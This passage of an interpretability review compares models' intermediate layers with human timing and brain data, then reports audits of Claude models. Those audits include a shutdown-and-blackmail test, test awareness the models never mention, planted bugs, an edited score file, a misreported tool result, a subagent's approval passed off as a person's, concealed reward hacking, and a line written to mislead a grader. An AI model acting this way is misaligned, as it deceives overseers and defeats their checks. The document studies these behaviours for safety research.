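The first five tasks also include items with no strong rival answer. For example, a salmon is plainly a fish, and some valid syllogisms have believable conclusions. These items are needed for comparison, because if the readout favoured wrong answers in the middle layers on every question, that pattern would not be evidence of conflict.

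### Measuring a change of mind

Let Δ(ℓ) be the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one at layer ℓ, read with the logit lens. Hu and colleagues summarise how Δ changes across the layers with two numbers. The first is the size of the change of mind, meaning how strongly the model favoured the wrong answer before it switched. A simple way to write it, for a model that ends with the correct answer ahead, is

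change of mind = max(0, −min over ℓ of Δ(ℓ)).

The second is the time to decision, the first layer from which the correct answer stays ahead:

time to decision = min{ℓ : Δ(k) > 0 for every layer k from ℓ to the last}

(The formula printed in the May 2025 version of the paper has a maximum here, which doesn't match the paper's own description.) For the invented four-layer runs about Illinois, the two measures come out as follows:

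| Run | Δ at layers 1 to 4 | Change of mind | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5, +1, +2, +3 | 0 | layer 1 |
| B | −1, −2, −0.5, +0.3 | 2 | layer 4 |
| Third run | −1, −2, −0.5, +3 | 2 | layer 4 |

A change of mind of 2 means Chicago was at one point e², or about 7.4, times as probable as Springfield. Unlike the output, the measures also distinguish the third run from run A. "Time" here means depth. All three runs pass through four layers and take equally long on a computer, whereas a person who hesitates takes longer.

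### Where the wrong answer leads first

Hu and colleagues report that models tended to favour the wrong answer at first on items where the researchers expected people to feel conflict. An earlier version of the paper, *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing* (2025), describes this pattern in three Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. When these models recalled capitals, the intermediate layers favoured the more populous city, and later layers strengthened the correct one. The pattern was similar when the prompt named both cities. The wrong answer competed much less when the models categorised animals, probably because that task is easy for both models and people.

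The gender sentences and the syllogisms were exceptions to the general pattern, possibly because of the form of the answers. "Chicago" is itself a tempting idea, but a model answers a syllogism with "valid" or "invalid", and the logit lens may favour one of these words at some layers regardless of the argument. In that case, ranking the wrong label above the right one would reveal little about how strongly a believable conclusion influences the model.

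Larger models did not always look more human-like. The capital-city curves suggest that this is because a model has to favour the wrong answer at first and then switch to the right one. GPT-2 favoured the wrong city at every layer and Llama-3.1 405B favoured the right one, so neither switched. The largest models may no longer favour the wrong answer at first, even on questions that still slow people down.

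### Predicting how people respond

Hu and colleagues tested whether the middle layers help predict human responses beyond what the final output can predict. They first predicted the responses from four quantities at the final layer: the model's overall uncertainty, the probability and rank of the correct answer, and its log-odds over the wrong one. They then added one measure of how such a quantity developed, such as its sum across layers or the layer where it changed fastest. When predicting signs of effort, such as response time, they used only the trials that people had answered correctly.

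Many of these additions improved the fit. Which ones helped most depended on the task, partly as the researchers had predicted. When people had to recall a capital, the rank of the correct answer across the layers of Llama-2 7B improved predictions of accuracy the most. The strength of the correct answer relative to its rival was more useful for predicting how often people pressed backspace. When both cities were on the screen, the relative measures helped most with accuracy and response time, as expected for a choice between two options. In the animal task, the largest gains were in predicting response time and the moment when people accelerated the mouse fastest.

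Two checks make it less likely that the final layer was a poor baseline or that the logit lens was misleading. Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with baseline quantities from the middle layer, since measurements from that layer alone might have been enough. They also tried the tuned lens on the models that had one, and it explained human responses about as well as the logit lens did.

The statistical evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of participants. The earlier version's regression for capitals allowed for differences between people but not between questions. If people are slow on one state for an unrelated reason, 56 slow responses can look like 56 pieces of evidence, even though there is only one set of layer readings for that state. There were also few questions, with 42 capitals and only 19 animals. With four final-layer quantities and all their interactions,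 the baseline for animals could already have up to 16 coefficients for each group of participants, which makes it hard to test another predictor. The result needs to be repeated on many new questions before anyone can say how much layer readings add in practice.

### Earlier layers and faster reading measures

Reading provides far more items, because every word is one. A word's surprisal is −log p(word | the words before it), and people tend to read surprising words more slowly. Several earlier studies found that surprisal from large language models matched human reading times worse than surprisal from small ones. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, suspected that the fault lay in using only the last layer. They calculated surprisal at every layer of 21 models with the logit lens, and measured how much it improved a regression that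 already included the length and frequency of the word and its two predecessors, as well as the predecessors' surprisal:

ΔLL = log-likelihood with the word's surprisal − log-likelihood without it

The comparison covers four kinds of human data. Gaze duration is the time the eyes rest on a word before first moving on, typically about 200 milliseconds. In self-paced reading, people press a button to see each new word. In the maze task, they choose which of two words continues the sentence. The N400 is a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The table gives ΔLL multiplied by 1,000, averaged over models, for three sets of texts.

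| Texts and measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Natural Stories, maze | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |
| UCL sentences, gaze duration | 22.6 | 25.1 | 5.0 |
| UCL sentences, N400 | 57.5 | 14.0 | 32.3 |
| Filler sentences, gaze duration | 8.9 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Filler sentences, maze | 4.7 | 7.5 | 83.2 |

For the Natural Stories texts, early layers best fit the data from people who pressed a button to read, while late layers best fit the data from people who chose between words (the maze task). Across all the data, Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that earlier layers match fast measures and later layers match slower ones. When they used each model's best layer, larger models generally fit human data at least as well as smaller ones, except on the Natural Stories maze data. Evaluating only the last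 layer had therefore missed predictions inside large models that more closely resemble human reading.

The link between depth and speed is less certain. The N400 result for the UCL sentences reverses depending on the readout. The logit lens fits best in the first fifth of the layers, while the tuned lens fits best in the last fifth (37.1, against 11.3 in the first). Gaze durations for the filler sentences fitted the late layers best. The link also did not appear in further measures, such as the time people spend rereading a word. In 13 languages, the last layer was rarely the best, but the best layers tended to be later than in English.

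Even where the pattern holds, the speed of the human response may not explain it. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from early layers resembles a simple count of which word follows which, while surprisal from later layers draws on more context. The maze task makes people use more context than ordinary reading does. Early layers may therefore match gaze durations because both depend mostly on nearby words, not because early layers correspond to the first 200 milliseconds of human processing. The best internal layer also improved on the last one mainly for long and rare words, which large models predict better than people do, so an early layer could fit human reading partly because it is a worse predictor.

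Other comparisons with reading don't settle the order. In *CogSteer* (2024), the correlation with eye movements peaked in the middle third of the layers of GPT-2 and Llama2-7B. In *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) studied Mamba, a model that updates a running memory instead of using attention. Each layer sets a "timestep" for each word, which controls how the layer updates its memory. These timesteps predicted human reading times even after the researchers accounted for GPT-2's surprisal, so this is another case where an internal quantity provides information beyond output probabilities. However, the timestep is a number in the model's equations, not the time the model spends on a word.

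### Brain responses over time

Brain recordings let researchers compare the order of the layers with events in a single person's head. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, by Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, used electrodes inside the skull and the 48 layers of GPT2-XL. For each layer, they tested how well its states predicted the recorded activity at intervals of 25 milliseconds, from two seconds before each word to two seconds after. They report that the order of the layers corresponds to the order of the brain's responses. (The journal published an *Author Correction* in April 2026.)

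Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, extended this to 22 models. Three people each listened to ten hours of audiobooks while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields from their brains. For nine layers of each model, the researchers fitted a linear map from brain activity to the layer's states, and found the time T(ℓ) around which the map worked best on new words. Their temporal score is the correlation between this time and the layer's depth:

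temporal score = corr(T(ℓ), depth of ℓ)

Averaged over nine models, the score was 0.99. Untrained models showed no such alignment, so stacking layers alone doesn't produce the order. Among the Pythia models, which differ only in size, the score rose from 0.44 at 14 million parameters to 0.96 at 12 billion. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it rose from 0.19 without context to 0.93 with a thousand words of context.

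The correlation of 0.99 is less precise than it sounds. It is based on nine points, each averaged over models, and it measures how steadily the times increase with depth, not how much they increase. Layers whose best times were 5 milliseconds apart would give as high a correlation as layers 50 milliseconds apart.

Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and language models share a "computational path", but part of the result may have a simpler explanation. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that information about the current word fades in a model's deeper layers while information about the next word builds up. A narrator speaks two or three words a second, so half a second after one word begins, the listener is often hearing the next. Deep layers could match late brain activity because both contain information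 about that next word. This would also fit the lower temporal scores of models such as BERT, which don't predict text from left to right, and the higher scores of large models with plenty of context. Raugel and colleagues did find similar scores for predictable and surprising words, but they sorted words by how predictable the current word was, not the next one.

Studies also differ on which layer best matches the brain. For GPT2-XL, Goldstein and colleagues found the best average match at layer 22 in a frontal language area, while *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) found it at layer 7 using magnetic recordings. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that the best layer is relatively earlier in larger models and varies between brain regions. A layer halfway up a model therefore has no fixed counterpart in the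 brain.

### Similar difficulty without a shared mechanism

A match with human timing is good evidence that a readout contains information about the question that the final output lacks, but weaker evidence about how the model works. Texts mention Chicago far more often than Springfield, and people hear about it more often too. This alone could put Chicago ahead in a model's middle layers and make a person hesitate, even if the model and the person resolve the conflict in unrelated ways. According to *Linguistics and human brain*, it is still disputed whether language models compute in layers of increasing complexity, as the brain does, or only reproduce similar behaviour.

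Human data can't show whether Chicago's early lead affects the model's answer. To test that, researchers could intervene on the model by weakening Chicago in the layers where it leads, then measure whether the final log-odds of Springfield rise. To test whether the middle layers resemble an early stage of human thought, they could make people answer under time pressure. If the resemblance holds, hurried people should make the most mistakes on the questions where the model's log-odds change most between the middle layers and the final output, even among questions whose rival cities are equally famous.

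## Reading the internal states of production models

When an AI assistant handles a company's email, researchers have no agreed list of correct intermediate steps and no human response times to compare with its layers. They usually have to judge a readout of its hidden states by whether it makes sense in context. Most published examples come from Anthropic, which can inspect its own Claude models. These examples mainly concern safety, such as whether a model represents its situation as a test, or its own action as deceptive, without saying so in its output.

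### A blackmail test

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it plays an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. They examined the model with the J-lens, which lists words that a hidden state tends to make more likely. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens listed "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. It also listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

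To test whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", from the middle layers. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each.

| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning calls the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

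Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes Claude as having "privately noticed" that the scenario was staged. But in most runs the model then wrote this in its reasoning, so a monitor who read that text would usually have known. The method also partly explains the fall from 71% to 3%, because it removes the directions that make the model say such words.

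The change in blackmail is more informative because it suggests that recognising the test was one reason for the model's good behaviour. However, the altered model still declined in 167 runs, mostly on ethical grounds. The comparison was with unaltered runs, so some of the change may come from the general disturbance of removing 28 directions. The readout also predicted the model's behaviour poorly. Just before the model's turn, it included "threatening" and "murder", but the unaltered model never attempted blackmail.

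Another experiment in the paper has a better comparison. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work, then tested it without interruptions. The test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had planted a fake software bug, and the model had to write a progress summary. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, and made words such as "truth" more common in the readout. Removing 176 related directions raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. Since the removal didn't make models dishonest in general, this is good evidence that the trained model used what the researchers had found with the lens.

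### Five transcripts

The other audits of ordinary Claude models are single transcripts.

| What happened | Words in the readout | What the transcript already showed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team | "fake", "injection", "fraud" | the model ignored the results and reported invented progress, without mentioning any suspicion |
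| Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and planted one | "panic", "fake" | the planted bug and the model's wavering |
| Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's score and edited the score file | "manipulation", "realistic" | the edit |
| Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one | "hiding", "secret" | the mismatch between the tool's result and the answer |
| Opus 4.6 had a subagent approve an action and treated this as a person's approval | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" | where the approval came from |

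In the four Opus 4.6 cases, an auditor with the full transcript could see what the model had done. The readout adds evidence that the model represented the act as improper at the time, which could help distinguish deception from carelessness. But a word such as "manipulation" in the readout may only describe the situation. In the tool case, "hiding" appeared before the tool returned the wrong result, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to instructions that described tool calls as private.

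The search results are the clearest example of something the reply concealed. According to the researchers, the model left them out because it had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. Confirming this would require weakening the suspicion inside the model and checking whether the reply changed.

### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can test a readout more strictly on a model whose fault they already know. Gurnee and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in the readout at the start of its responses. When they made the response begin with "I", these words were common in the readouts from the misbehaving versions and almost absent from those of a normal model. Nothing in the requests or the visible start of the response suggested deception.

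However, the words were already common after the model had trained on documents describing ways to cheat, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat in practice, so they may partly reflect those documents. They were also less frequent across the first 20 tokens the model wrote itself than at the forced "I".

The other model had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which are programs that score responses during training, and to conceal this from users. The researchers tried three kinds of prompt: unrelated questions, requests that trigger a bias, and questions about the model itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 J-lens words for all three, even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". The logit lens found neither word in this model, and neither appeared in the comparison model. The J-lens can therefore reveal a planted objective that ordinary answers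 don't mention, but these results don't show that an auditor who didn't know about the fault would pick those two words from the list.

### Describing a hidden state in sentences

A list of words doesn't say how the words relate. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a readout at Anthropic that produces several short passages of text instead. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a hidden state h in place of a token and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only that description and tries to rebuild the state:

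h → z → ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The researchers measure success as the share of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average state. Always guessing the average gives 0 and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two models could end up using a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. This keeps the descriptions readable but may also carry over Opus's guesses about how a model thinks. To test for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions,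 shuffled their points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

### Testing the descriptions

The researchers also used five tests in which they could predict what a state should contain. Scores rose during training, but sometimes only a little. On a classification test for Opus 4.6, the score rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the original text would probably score highly too.

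Many specific claims in the descriptions were false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that didn't. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. All these checks compare claims with the text, so they don't measure how often claims about the model's reasoning are false.

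Editing a description gives more direct evidence. In one experiment, the instructions to Opus 4.6 implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one state, rebuilt the state from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model. It then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't specify a number, so the state probably represented which numbers would be rewarded. But the effect was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

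In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an answer, found that a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model was still reading the question. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the misreported answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't conclude that the model had planned to deceive.

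### Tests that a model doesn't mention

To estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognises a test without saying so, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response. They counted the response as aware if a grader found a clear reference to an evaluation in any of the 50 descriptions. More than 5% of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. In a control set of 50 transcripts of real programming work, two responses counted as aware, both from conversations about designing evaluations.

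With so few controls, the 4% is uncertain, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Small errors also add up, because a response counts if any one of 50 descriptions is flagged. If the method wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, it would flag about 5% of responses. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable. When the researchers rewrote prompts to look more like real use, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations. It also rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away.

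The method can also miss what the model states openly in its writing. In the blackmail scenario, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the written reasoning did, partly because they covered only 50 tokens of a long response. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every position in a long transcript is impractical.

### Recognising danger in open models

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) applied the J-lens to six small, publicly downloadable models and compared each model's original 16-bit weights with 8-bit and 4-bit versions. This reduction in precision, called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run but may weaken its safety training.

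They used 313 dangerous requests and 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. At the last token of each prompt, they counted how many of the lens's top 100 words at each layer were on a fixed list about danger, illegality and refusal, then added the counts across layers to get a total T. Their recognition score is how well T separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. A separate model graded the answers to the dangerous requests.

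| Model | Recognition, 16-bit | Recognition, 4-bit | Harmful answers, 16-bit | Harmful answers, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B with refusals removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |

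Reducing the weights to 8 bits hardly changed recognition. At 4 bits, recognition fell noticeably only in Qwen3-1.7B. That model also gave slightly fewer harmful answers, so the internal score didn't predict the change in behaviour. The 34.5% for the model with extra safety training may be too high, because that model calls the request illegal and then suggests an alternative, and the grader tends to mark such answers as harmful.

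Prosvirnin and colleagues interpret the score of 0.593 as a loss of danger recognition. But the lens may partly be detecting the words the model is about to write, because the word list includes refusal language and the readout comes just before the answer begins. Han and colleagues found the same problem in written reasoning. If the lens is detecting upcoming words, removing refusals would lower the score even when the model still recognised the danger, and the safety-trained model would keep its high score because its answers begin by mentioning illegality. A classifier that read only the prompts might also separate the two sets, so the scores alone don't show how much the model's own processing contributes.

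### Readouts in system cards

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now include some of this work. Anthropic tried several readouts as practical tools in its alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. For the later Mythos Preview, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training transcript in which the model used a macro against instructions and added the line "No_macro_used=True". According to the descriptions of the model's hidden states, this line was a way to mislead a grader. The model's text contained no such reasoning, but anyone who checked the script could find the macro.

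In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes destructive actions for a user, and that internal analyses indicate the model is aware these actions are transgressive. Anthropic also describes the model's reasoning text as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. If this trend continues, developers will need internal readouts more.

Release decisions that depended on a readout of a model's internal states are harder to identify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes its analyses of internals in a chapter on the reliability of the alignment assessment. In the summary, Anthropic rates the overall alignment risk as very low because the model shows no new concerning properties compared with Fable 5, and because the model's ability to act covertly doesn't reduce Anthropic's confidence. Neither reason refers to a readout. Fraser-Taliente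 and colleagues plan to include checks for unspoken test awareness in future pre-release audits.

### False alarms, replication and a fault in the training data

Most of these findings are case reports. Researchers chose transcripts in which something had gone wrong, then looked for words that fit. To judge how strongly the word "fraud" indicates a problem, one would also need to know how often it appears in transcripts where nothing was wrong, including honest discussions of fraud.

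Gurnee and colleagues scored test awareness in Opus 4.6 as the average log-probability that the J-lens gave to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared this score with the autoencoder, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions. The score ranked a flagged position above an unflagged one 85% of the time. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the flagged positions would also catch about a quarter of the others. The autoencoder would have flagged only about 160 of the more than 24,000 positions caught. The autoencoder can also be wrong, so even those 160 aren't confirmed cases of test awareness.

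Outsiders can't rerun the Claude audits because Anthropic doesn't release the weights. They can test the methods on other models, since Anthropic has published the J-lens code, as well as trained autoencoders for open models. But a replication on Qwen can't show whether Opus 4.6's internal states represented a particular transcript as a possible test.

Realistic cases are still valuable because they can lead to facts that researchers can check without the readout. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned drinking vodka and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, whereas the J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian that early. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian,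 which supports the autoencoder's descriptions. In all five transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated prompts into English for training but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples of such mismatched pairs.
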